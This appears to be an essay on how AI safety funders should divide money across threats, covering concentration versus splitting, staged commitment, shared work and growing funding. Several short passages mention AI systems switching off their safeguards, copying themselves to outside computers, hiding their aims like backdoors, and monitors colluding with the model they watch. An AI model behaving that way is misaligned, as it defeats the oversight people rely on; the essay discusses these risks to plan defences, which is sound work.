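Suppose now that there are two threats and only one of them will turn out to matter. A funder thinks the more likely one has a probability p. Let B be the budget, and f(B) the result of spending all of it on one effort. Concentrating on the likelier threat achieves p × f(B) on average. With an even split, half the budget will have gone to the right threat whichever it is, so the result is f(B/2). Concentration is better when

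p > f(B/2) / f(B)

So the probability that the funder's best guess is right has to be higher than the fraction of the full result that half the money would achieve. If half the money would achieve nothing, any best guess is good enough, even one barely more than 50% likely to be right. If half the money would achieve 70% of the full result, the funder needs to be more than 70% sure.

The funder could also divide the money unevenly, which makes the single bet harder to justify. This table gives the probability above which concentration wins, using the illustrative curves from earlier:

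| Returns | Budget | To beat an even split | To beat every split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold of $10m | $10m | 50% | 50% |
| S-shaped curve | $10m | 50% | 50% |
| Unknown threshold, $1m to $100m | $10m | 70% | 76% |
| Diminishing, ln(1 + x/10) | $30m | 66% | 80% |
| S-shaped curve | $30m | 77% | 85% |

When the budget is small and returns are increasing, a funder who doesn't know which threat will matter should still put all the money into the more likely one and accept that the choice may be wrong. When returns are diminishing, a funder with $30m should put everything into one threat only if it is at least four times as likely as the other. With $100m, it has to be at least eleven times as likely. Severity counts in the same way as probability, so a threat that is half as likely as another but twice as severe should get the same amount.

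Probability alone isn't enough to choose a threat, because some outcomes may already be settled. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two city councils that each seem, to a campaigner, to have an even chance of passing a bill. In the first, the members are undecided. In the second, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying probably does more good in the first.

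Forethought's model assumes that a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. The gain in probability is then proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the true probability of success, so effort helps most when q is near one half. If a funder doesn't know q, the expected gain is proportional to m(1 − m) minus the variance of q, where m is the funder's average estimate of q.

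If a threat definitely has a 50% chance of going well, q(1 − q) is 0.25. If it is equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% chance, the average is still 50%, but the gain from effort is about 25 times smaller. Forethought warns that the model doesn't suit every problem, because effort can shift the odds far more for some problems than for others. The difference is still a reason not to put all effort into a threat just because its outcome is uncertain.

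### Worldview diversification

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, made the best-known case for hedging by a large funder in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, such as reducing global catastrophes, helping farm animals or helping the world's poorest people. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

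Karnofsky began with the case against it. Corporate campaigns for farm animals seemed to improve a year of a hen's life for about a cent, while the best global health charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times better if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and worthless if hens don't matter morally. The true ratio is unlikely to be near one, so one worldview is probably much better than the other, and a funder who wants the highest expected value could back only its best guess.

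Karnofsky's reply relied on the funder being unsure enough to regard several worldviews as having roughly similar expected value, and on strongly diminishing returns. He guessed that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money for a cause like AI risk would do only about twice as much good.

A footnote to *Worldview diversification* gives an example in which one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and putting all the money behind one worldview achieves only twice as much as putting a tenth behind it. If a tenth of the money achieves X behind an ordinary worldview, splitting the money equally among all ten achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. Putting it all behind the best one achieves 2 × 5X = 10X, so spreading does 40% more good.

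An uneven split does better than either. If ten times the money always does twice as much good, the best split gives 53% to the leading worldview and about 5% to each of the others, and achieves about 15.7X. So even when it is right to hedge, it can be best to give the leading worldview about ten times as much as any other.

The conclusion depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Karnofsky's guess implies that results grow as money to the power of 0.3. If the power were 0.75, close to what Fortin and Currie found for citations in biology and ecology, ten times the money would do 5.6 times as much good, and concentrating would achieve 28X, compared with 14X for an even spread. The two plans break even at a power of about 0.45. Fortin and Currie studied individual researchers rather than whole causes, so their findings don't refute Karnofsky's guess, but a moderately higher guess would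 reverse the result.

Diversification can also protect against mistakes about which worldview is best. In an example from the same footnotes, one unknown worldview is actually worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. The even spread then achieves at least 1,008X, because it is certain to fund the most valuable worldview, while the single bet averages about 208X. For AI safety, this suggests giving every serious threat some money in case one turns out to be far more important than it looks. However, a share below an effort's threshold gives no useful protection.

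Some of Karnofsky's other reasons don't depend on returns. One is fairness. People with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would control most of the money, that whoever did would give something to everybody's cause. This is a good answer to premise 4 of the dilution argument, which counts only the total reduction in danger. Another is option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. A funder that already employs people who understand several causes can quickly expand its work on any of them if its best guess changes. Open Philanthropy therefore said in 2016 that it would accept less cost-effective grants if they added to its knowledge or capacity.

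Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for people giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anybody highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. Small AI safety donors therefore can't cite it as a reason to divide their own gifts. The field as a whole might still end up diversified if these donors disagree about where to give.

### Starting several efforts and choosing later

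A funder can start several efforts at a small scale, learn from them, and then concentrate on the best, an approach called staged commitment. Suppose a funder has $30m, six threats are equally likely to be the one that matters, and a defence against any of them costs $20m. An even split gives each defence $5m, which is too little for any to work, and funding one at random has a 17% chance of success. But the funder could spend $1m studying each threat and put the remaining $24m into defending against the one that then looked most serious. If the studies let it identify the right threat half the time, the chance of success is 50%.

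The economic theory of parallel research began with weapons development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) advised the US Air Force to run competing projects during the early, cheaper stages. He thought this was most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10m, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of being a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50m and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100m and 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes and finishes one, choosing a good design if there is one.

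| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of finishing within 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88m | 51 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $91m | 46 months | 78% |
| Up to three, one after another | $80m | 66 months | 40% |

Scherer reports most of these figures, and the rest follow from Nelson's assumptions. Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second costs $10m and often saves $50m. If each month of delay costs $1m, building three at once is best. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, where the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest.

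Running trials in a few rounds can capture much of the benefit of running them all at once and of running them one at a time. Scherer calculated the most profitable plan for a search where each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. If all the trials run at once, the best plan is 108 trials, with a 66% chance of at least one success. With two rounds, the searcher plans up to 174 trials but cancels the second round if the first succeeds. The chance of success rises to 83% and profit rises substantially, but the average search takes 1.4 years instead of one. A third or fourth round adds little profit. This suggests that, for a safety funder, one serious review between rounds may be worth much more than none and nearly as much as several.

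These trials all cost the same, and in such cases Scherer found it cheapest to start with a few and add more in each round, since an early success makes the rest unnecessary. Staged commitment instead starts with many efforts and narrows to a few, which makes sense only if the early stage is much cheaper than the later one, as in Nelson's example.

The Air Force needs only one aircraft, so Nelson's reasoning applies most directly to choosing between competing approaches to one threat, such as different ways of detecting deception in AI models. When the choice is between threats, the early stage has to show which are serious or which the field can do something about.

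### The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb

The most famous parallel programme is the American effort to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in an atomic bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a committee reviewed four methods on 23 May 1942 and recommended pushing all of them as fast as possible. Three methods separated out the useful kind of uranium, using gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnetic separation. The fourth was the pile, an early nuclear reactor, which could make plutonium. Scherer counts five approaches, each expected to cost about $100m.

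The project's leaders were often tempted to concentrate on fewer methods. That autumn, they considered putting all the money into the electromagnetic method, which was ahead of the others thanks to Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley, but James Conant, one of the programme's heads, talked them out of it. By December, Atomic Archive reports, a review committee was recommending only a small electromagnetic plant because it doubted that Lawrence could produce enough uranium to matter, but Conant disagreed with that too.

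In December 1941, the favoured methods of enriching uranium were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. The Manhattan Project cancelled its centrifuge plant in November 1942, and the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with Lawrence's electromagnetic separation. Backing only one of the early favourites would have been a mistake, and backing only Lawrence's method might have been too. Centrifuges still weren't a bad idea, since poorer countries later came to prefer them.

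Conant called the centrifuge project the "weakest horse" in October 1942, but the Nuclear Museum describes the struggle to end it as long and bitter. Staged commitment depends on closing efforts that have staff, supporters and sometimes promising results. A funder can make this easier by agreeing in advance what would count as success and when it will decide whether to continue.

The Manhattan Project, often used as an argument for boldness, is a poor precedent for spreading a small budget. Its leaders were willing to pay for every route regardless of cost, and $100m in 1942 was enough to give each one a real chance. They also kept four routes going into production, far more than would be best under Nelson's model. Urgency and a huge budget made that reasonable, but AI safety has far fewer people, even if it may be as urgent.

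### When starting small fails

Staging doesn't help if the funder learns nothing from small efforts. In the $30m example, if the six studies can't distinguish the threats, the chance of success stays at 17%. This is a particular danger with all-or-nothing problems. Completing 99 of the 100 steps in a proof can be nearly worthless if nobody finds the last one, and a researcher at step 50 may not know whether 50 steps remain or 5,000. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain almost all of its difficulty, so quick progress on the other parts is weak evidence of how much work remains.

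Small efforts probably produce more knowledge about threats than about solutions. A few people can test whether current AI models help with hacking, or whether the models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching. In a year, the same people may learn very little about whether a theory of alignment will succeed. The staging of the Resolution grant reflects this difference. Part of the $52m that Coefficient Giving held back depends on hiring, which a funder can judge within a year or two, and none of it depends on solving alignment.

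The studies can also use up money needed for the main effort. If a defence costs $25m rather than $20m, spending $6m on studies leaves the funder $1m short, and the plan fails even if the studies identify the right threat. Picking a threat blindly would have had a 17% chance of success. The funder could instead study only two or three threats, or skip the studies and commit to one threat at once.

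Time may be the tightest constraint. In Nelson's example, building prototypes one after another is no more likely to meet a 45-month deadline than building one, because a second prototype takes too long. If dangerous AI systems are three years away and a useful study takes a year, a funder has time for perhaps one round of learning before the large efforts must begin hiring. Faster research tools could shorten the study, but they wouldn't speed up some evidence, such as whether a government will act on a warning. A funder with very little time should start the large efforts it already believes in and run the studies alongside them, even though some of that money will go to the wrong threat.

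## Work that serves several threats, and threats that must all be met

A funder who can't wait to learn which threat will matter might look for work that protects against several. The calculations so far leave out such work because they assume money spent on one threat does nothing for the others. They also add up the results for separate threats, although stopping an engineered pandemic is worth little if misaligned AI then kills everyone.

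### What carries over

Shared work reduces the danger from more than one type of threat. For example, Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes monitoring and access controls against both misalignment and misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. Software that flags a user asking how to grow a virus can also flag a model trying to switch off its own safeguards, and the same staff can respond in either case.

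Monitoring carries over less well from one threat to another when the monitor is an AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the ways AI could go badly, points out that extra monitors would be useless if they all colluded with the model they were watching. According to the essay, current models probably don't do this, but later ones might. Monitors that colluded with other AIs might still catch human criminals, so the same system could work against one threat but not the other.

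Information security also helps against several threats. Measures that stop a thief from copying a model also make it harder for the model to copy itself to outside computers. They do little to prevent a coup by the people who run the AI company, since those people already have access.

Only part of the work on model evaluations, which test what a model can do, carries over from one threat to another. Evaluators can reuse their testing software, their agreements with companies and their skill at getting a model to do its best, but they need virologists to write the biology questions and hackers to write the hacking ones. The results can carry over too. SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* notes that measured abilities in biology and hacking grow together, so a jump in one is some warning about the other. In incident response, too, a team that can withdraw a model within an hour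 is useful whatever the model has done, but after that a hacked hospital needs engineers and an outbreak needs doctors.

A vaccine stockpile is at the other extreme, since it protects against one pathogen or a few related ones. Many biological defences are broader, but still don't protect against non-biological threats. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. An air filter can remove a previously unknown virus, but it can't stop someone hacking a power grid. The foundation has separate funding areas for biology, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models.

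In most of these cases, efforts against different threats can share fixed costs, such as security, access to models or a team on call. Sharing them lowers the minimum size of each effort, but each still has to hire its own specialists.

### Carry-over in the worked example

To illustrate the effect of carry-over with made-up figures, suppose there are two equally grave threats and $10m to spend, and that spending $x million on a threat removes a fraction f(x) = x²/(x² + 100) of it, which gives an S-shaped curve. If work on one threat does nothing to reduce the other, spending all $10m on one threat removes more (0.50 of a threat) than splitting the money equally (0.20 of each, or 0.40 in total).

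Now suppose that half of each effort's work also helps against the other threat. If the funder spends all $10m on one threat, the other gets the equivalent of $5m of work, for a total of 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. If the funder splits the money, each threat gets its own $5m plus the equivalent of $2.5m from the other effort. The curve gives 0.36 for each threat at $7.5m, or 0.72 in total.

Splitting now does slightly better than concentrating, but the division hardly matters any more. Splitting overtakes concentration when a little under a quarter of the work carries over, and its lead never exceeds about 0.02. The carry-over raises the best total from 0.50 to 0.72, so a funder would gain much more by finding work with a high carry-over than by getting the division exactly right.

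### When work on one threat makes another worse

Work on one threat can also make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to everybody, including a user who wants a pathogen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. The LessWrong post *alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment might instead help against misuse. The effect probably depends on whether developers train the model to obey its user, which helps a terrorist, or to refuse dangerous requests from anybody, which hinders one.

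Decisions about who can use the best models involve a similar conflict. According to *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, restricting them to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder but can concentrate power, while distributing them widely has the opposite effects. The essay favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

Suppose an effort removes half of one threat but makes an equally grave threat worse by a fifth. Its net benefit is then equivalent to removing 30% of one threat, not 50%. This may still be the best use of the money, but a field whose people all work on the first threat could easily miss the harm to the second. It could be worth paying a few people to work on each threat and criticise everyone else's plans, even if they are too few to build any defences.

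### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment and treating both as the work of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Such a coalition could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. Ngo argued that defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

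Part of the case is technical. As AI systems become more independent, misusing one will increasingly mean giving it a goal and letting it get on with the job. After that first instruction, its behaviour may look much like that of an AI that chose the goal itself. Ngo gave several examples of problems that researchers study separately but that have a lot in common:

- Monitoring what an AI does requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring what its users do.
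- An AI that hides its real aims until the right moment resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted to change its behaviour. In both cases researchers have to find the rare inputs that set it off.
- A secret message from one AI that makes another misbehave resembles a jailbreak, in which a person writes a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) questioned whether those two categories were useful. In a scenario Grace considered likely, AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about. It is hard to say whether the people or the AI is at fault.

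Ngo also had a political reason for wanting a shared frame. People who fear small groups, such as terrorists, worry about AI being too widely available, while people who fear governments and large companies worry about too few people controlling it. Ngo suspected this difference could come to divide Democrats and Republicans, and wanted to keep AI safety from splitting into two camps.

If Ngo is right about the technical overlap, the field's effort is spread less thinly than a list of threats suggests. Two teams that build monitoring tools for different threats could merge and lose very little. Renaming the threats does not increase this overlap, though, because it depends on the work itself. The proposal suits monitoring and backdoor detection well, but it suits alignment training badly if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that such training can help human wrongdoers.

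Ngo's own example of bioweapons also shows that a policy against one misaligned coalition may help another. If terrorists are the main danger, restricting open-source AI makes sense. If states are the main danger, Ngo said, open-source AI might be desirable because it helps defenders, and the states will have powerful AI regardless. Some dangers involve no coalition, such as an attacker who wants to destroy rather than rule, or a slow decline with many small causes.

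### Work that is too general

Work meant to help against every threat can be too general to stop any of them. For example, a test of a model's overall capability won't show a hospital which of its systems to repair.

At least one AI company has used the dilution argument in its official safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent and then works backwards to the ways its models could cause them. The developer says this lets it focus on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". The policy also gives the company a reason not to work on threats it considers theoretical, which may include misalignment.

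*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the proposal that society should work on human frailty, a cause of many disasters, instead of studying doomsday scenarios. It replies that preventing the relevant kinds of frailty may require studying those scenarios. Advice to make better decisions must specify which decisions, and the details differ between a laboratory leak and a runaway AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly objects to treating existential risk as a single step from advanced intelligence to extinction, and divides it into claims that researchers can investigate separately.

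The disadvantage of general work depends on the returns curve. Suppose a general project addresses two threats at once, but each dollar does less against either threat than a dollar of specialised work. On the S-shaped curve, a $10m general project beats a $10m specialised one if its dollars are at least 58% as effective against each threat. With a hard threshold of $10m, a general project of the same size achieves nothing even if its dollars are 90% as effective, because it does the equivalent of only $9m of specialised work against each threat. General work is therefore a good way to avoid spreading funds too thin when returns rise gradually, but a bad one when each threat has its own high threshold.

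### Multiplying the chances of survival

If any one catastrophe is enough to end civilisation, and the threats are independent, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses this formula to study how long civilisations last. It starts by assuming that every survival rate from zero to 100% is equally likely for each threat, so the average rate is one half and the average chance of surviving six threats is one in 64. This assumption reflects ignorance about the threats rather than evidence of danger, but the example shows how quickly the chance of survival falls as threats are added.

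The same curve and $10m budget, with no carry-over, give these chances of surviving two threats:

| Chance that each threat is fatal if ignored | No effort | Concentration | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 36% |
| 90% | 1% | 5.5% | 7.8% |

In the middle row, each threat is 50% likely to be fatal. Concentrating on one threat halves its danger to 25% and leaves the other at 50%, so the chance of survival is 0.75 × 0.50, or 37.5%. Splitting the effort cuts each danger by a fifth, to 40%, so the chance is 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%. When each threat is 90% likely to be fatal, the chance is 0.55 × 0.10, or 5.5%, with concentration and 0.28 × 0.28, or 7.8%, with splitting.

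The ranking reverses because success against one threat is wasted if the other kills everyone anyway. Let d be the chance that each threat is fatal if ignored, and let f₁ and f₂ be the fractions of the two threats that the efforts remove. Multiplying out the chance of survival gives

(1 − d)² + d(1 − d)(f₁ + f₂) + d²f₁f₂

The sum f₁ + f₂ matters when only one of the threats would have been fatal, and the product f₁f₂ when both would have been. Concentration has the larger sum, 0.50 against 0.40, but its product is zero because it does nothing about one threat, while splitting has a product of 0.04. As d rises, it becomes more likely that both threats would be fatal, so the product matters more. Splitting overtakes concentration when d passes about 71%.

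The same 71% threshold applies to the earlier choice between three efforts at $10m and six at $5m, which is this choice made three times. If six threats were each 71% likely to be fatal, the chance of surviving them all without any effort would be about one in 1,800. Few people are that pessimistic. If the estimates are lower and the threats are independent, the dilution argument still holds when multiplying instead of adding, though concentration's lead in the table is at most 1.5 percentage points.

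The reversal also happens only if half-sized efforts achieve something. With a hard threshold of $10m, concentration is better even when both threats are 90% likely to be fatal. It removes one threat completely, which gives a 10% chance of survival, while splitting leaves the chance at 1%. Carry-over helps splitting. If half of the work carries over on the S-shaped curve, splitting gives the better chance of survival at 50% danger (46% against 45%) as well as at 90% (18% against 15%).

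### Threats that arrive together

Independence is a strong assumption. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists many things that must all go right for humanity to survive misaligned AI. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, the leading companies have to recognise a real solution, and governments must not get in the way. Soares nevertheless warns against simply multiplying the chances. They are correlated because a world competent enough to do one of these things is more likely to manage the rest, so survival is likelier than the product suggests. (Soares still puts the chance of ruin above 90%.)

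When the threats are correlated, survival is more likely but the case for concentrating effort is weaker. In the next table, each threat is assumed to be 50% likely to be fatal if ignored, and only the relationship between the two varies.

| Relation between the threats | Concentration | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Never both fatal | 25% | 20% |
| Independent | 37.5% | 36% |
| Both fatal or neither | 50% | 52% |

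If the two threats are never both fatal, the results add, as in the original dilution argument, and concentrating on one threat beats splitting by the widest margin. If they are fatal only together, concentrating achieves nothing, because the other threat is still fatal. In general, splitting does better when, if one threat would be fatal, the other has more than a 71% chance of being fatal too. Someone who thinks each threat is unlikely can therefore still have good reason to split if they expect both to follow from the same failure, such as governments losing control of AI development.

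Soares's list also shows that the problem can arise within a single threat. A field that worked only on misalignment and funded only technical research might produce a solution that no company used. Even a field that concentrates on one threat has to divide its people among the things that must go right to avert it.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends stacking several safety techniques so that one can fail without disaster, but this helps little if the techniques tend to fail together. When defences guard against different threats and the world has to survive both, failing together is an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that both threats are certain to arrive. Two independent defences that each work 80% of the time stop both threats 64% of the time, while one shared defence with the same reliability stops both 80% of the time. Shared work is therefore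 more valuable when every threat must be met, provided that making it general hasn't made it less reliable.

### When one threat is more dangerous

When threats must all be met, extra money is better spent on the more dangerous one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two threats that the world has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 3.2% (4% × 80%). If the chances were added instead of multiplied, the second improvement would look eight times as large as the first.

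Elga and colleagues assume that each dollar spent on a threat raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount, with no thresholds or diminishing returns. For each threat, they divide the current chance of surviving it by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. The best plan is to fund the threat with the lowest ratio until its ratio equals the next lowest, then raise both ratios together. Suppose the chances of surviving two threats are 20% and 40%, and $100m could add 40 percentage points to either. The best plan is to spend $75m on the more dangerous threat and $25m on the other, which raises the chance of surviving each to 50% and the chance of surviving both to 25%. An even split gives 24%, as does spending everything on the more dangerous threat.

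In Elga and colleagues' first experiment, 783 people in the United States divided an imaginary $100m among three independent disasters. On average, they spread the money more evenly than was best and gave too little to the disasters that the world was least likely to survive. Describing the choices differently didn't help, even when the researchers told participants how many times larger each survival chance would become if it received the whole budget. The participants weren't professional funders, and the model leaves out the minimum sizes that matter most to the dilution argument. Still, the experiment suggests that people spread money too evenly even when there is some mathematical reason to spread it. The researchers recommend showing decision-makers complete plans, each with its effect on the overall risk, rather than asking them to compare projects one by one.

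The adjustment for danger is small when threats are unlikely. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that if no risk is above about 10%, adding up the reductions in risk gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the chances of survival. Elga agreed that the difference is modest. If the chances of surviving two threats are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first adds only 10% more to the overall chance of survival than the same improvement in the second.

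### Whether to meet every threat

Because the chances of surviving each threat are multiplied together, each defence is also more valuable when the others succeed. The same is true in public health, where a child saved from measles can still die of malaria. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that judging a programme only by its effect on its target disease may significantly understate its benefits, because people who expect to escape one disease have more reason to protect themselves from the others. Similarly, a donor who cares only about misaligned AI still benefits when somebody else reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic, because a pandemic is then less likely to undo the donor's own successes.

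Averting several catastrophes may not be worthwhile, even when averting each one alone would be. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters that would each halve future consumption. Society would give up at most 40% of its consumption to avert one of them, and at most 60%, rather than 80%, to avert both, because paying for the first leaves it poorer and makes the second payment a greater sacrifice. If averting each disaster costs 35%, averting either one alone is worthwhile, but the best plan is to avert only one.

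Martin and Pindyck also found that averting the worst catastrophe first and then considering the others can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the best plan averts the second and third of three catastrophes but not the first, even though averting the first has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost. However, they study lost consumption rather than extinction, and the effect depends on costs being large relative to the whole economy. AI safety grants of a few million dollars are far too small for that, so the result is not a good reason for the field to leave a threat unmet.

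## Whether the argument holds as AI safety funding grows

The dilution argument assumes a small field. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors gave about $9m to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400m, and it plans to spend over $1bn in 2026. This growth would have ended most worries about spreading money too thinly if the most efficient size of an effort had stayed the same, but that size may have grown too. The number of people in the field has certainly grown much more slowly than the money.

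### What the funding figures count

The $9m covers all donors but the later figures cover only one funder, so the field's total has grown even faster than these figures show. Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure for 2025, $351m, up from $168m in 2024. Its figure covers technical research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), so policy grants may explain the gap. In August 2026 it committed $352m, about as much as in all of 2025. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150m so far in 2026, and part of that also belongs in the total if AI-assisted pathogens are considered one of the threats.

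Some of the $1bn committed will pay for work in 2027 and later, because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

For the field as a whole, the best source is *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists 11 funders. Its figures add up to about $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. Both totals are rough, because the bulletin counts some money twice when funders give through each other. Its $350m for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is double the amount for the first half of the year, and its $250m for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess. The bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic giving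 to AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5bn.

The most striking forecasts cover charitable giving of every kind. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37bn to $100bn a year once both companies were publicly traded. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this is a modelled projection that depends on both listings. Global health, farm animals and medical research will compete for the same money. As an illustration, a 5% share of Ransohoff's range would give AI safety $1.9bn to $5bn a year.

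### What Anthropic's listing has changed

One of those listings took place on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public at a valuation of $1.5tn. It raised $81.3bn, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112bn at the offer price. A month earlier, the pledge was worth nearly $80bn at the latest private price. It is voluntary and revocable according to Anthropic's own filing, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

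The listing gave these promises a market price but has released little money so far. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, but Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that $156bn could eventually go to charity. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) breaks this down into $80bn from a new Anthropic fund, $23bn in staff pledges and $53bn in matching gifts from the company. The founders' $112bn must be mostly on top of this total, since it is far larger than the $23bn in staff pledges.

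None of this is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the new fund, subject to stockholder approval. It suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic says most of its work on its mission, including safety research, happens inside the company. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which some AI policy work requires.

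These sums are also one-off, not annual. If, for example, the $156bn and the founders' $112bn reached charities evenly over ten years and 5% went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.3bn a year, which is less than it expects to receive from existing funders in 2026. That would be a very large increase, but smaller than the hundredfold one the headlines might suggest.

### The break-even test

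A funder can test whether the dilution argument applies by comparing its budget with the number of threats multiplied by the most efficient size of an effort. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, funding work on all n threats is worthwhile once the budget passes s√(n(n − 1)), or very nearly s × (n − ½), where s is the most efficient size. For six threats, raising s from $10m to $100m raises this threshold from about $55m to about $550m.

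The test can also be run backwards to find how large the most efficient size could be, for a given budget, before the funder should start dropping threats. The budgets below for 2017, 2025 and 2026 are the estimates above, and the $5bn is the top of the illustrative range.

| Budget for a year | Limit with six threats | Limit with 24 threats |
|---|---|---|
| $9m (2017) | $1.6m | $0.4m |
| $550m (2025) | $100m | $23m |
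| $1.8bn (2026) | $330m | $77m |
| $5bn | $910m | $210m |

In 2017 the dilution argument was very plausible. With 24 threats, a funder would have had to drop some unless $400,000 was enough for an efficient effort, and that barely pays for a team of two or three. In 2026 a funder would have to drop some only if an efficient effort needed more than $77m a year. Redwood's new grant is worth about $35m a year, so the 2026 money, split evenly, could pay for two organisations of Redwood's size on each of the 24 threats. If the average commitment covers two years of work, the 2026 limits are half as large, at about $160m and $38m.

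Concentrating funds can now be a worse mistake than spreading them. Suppose there is $1.8bn to spend on six threats. If the most efficient size for an effort is $100m, an even split removes 90% of each threat, the equivalent of 5.4 threats in total, while spending everything on one threat removes nearly all of that one. If the most efficient size is $1bn, an even split removes the equivalent of only 0.5 threats, compared with 0.76 for a single effort and 0.9 for two efforts of $900m each. So the argument against spreading effort too thin could still be right with 200 times as much money as in 2017, if efforts need to be very large.

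The test treats all threats alike, but a programme to stockpile masks and a programme to align superintelligent AI won't have the same most efficient size. A funder could easily be past the break-even point for one and far short of it for the other.

### What moves the most efficient size

Compute is the most obvious reason an effort might need more money than it used to. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for more compute, and for higher salaries so that they can compete for the best people. Suppose an effort needs 100 people. At $300,000 each, including everything they use, it costs $30m a year, and a funder should support all six threats if it has more than about $160m. At $1m each, the effort costs $100m a year and that threshold rises to about $550m. The funder then needs more than three times as much money to justify the same spread, even though the research hasn't changed.

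Some work also has to keep pace with the leading AI companies. A method for detecting deception in last year's models may fail on this year's, and engineers at those companies may ignore results from models much weaker than their own. Suppose the most efficient size for an effort on one threat starts at $50m a year and triples every year, while the field's annual budget starts at $1.8bn and grows by half every year. The field can afford to work on all 24 threats at first. After three years its budget has grown to $6.1bn, but an efficient effort costs $1.35bn, and the best plan is to fund work on only five threats. The field could then be spread too thin even though its budget had more than tripled.

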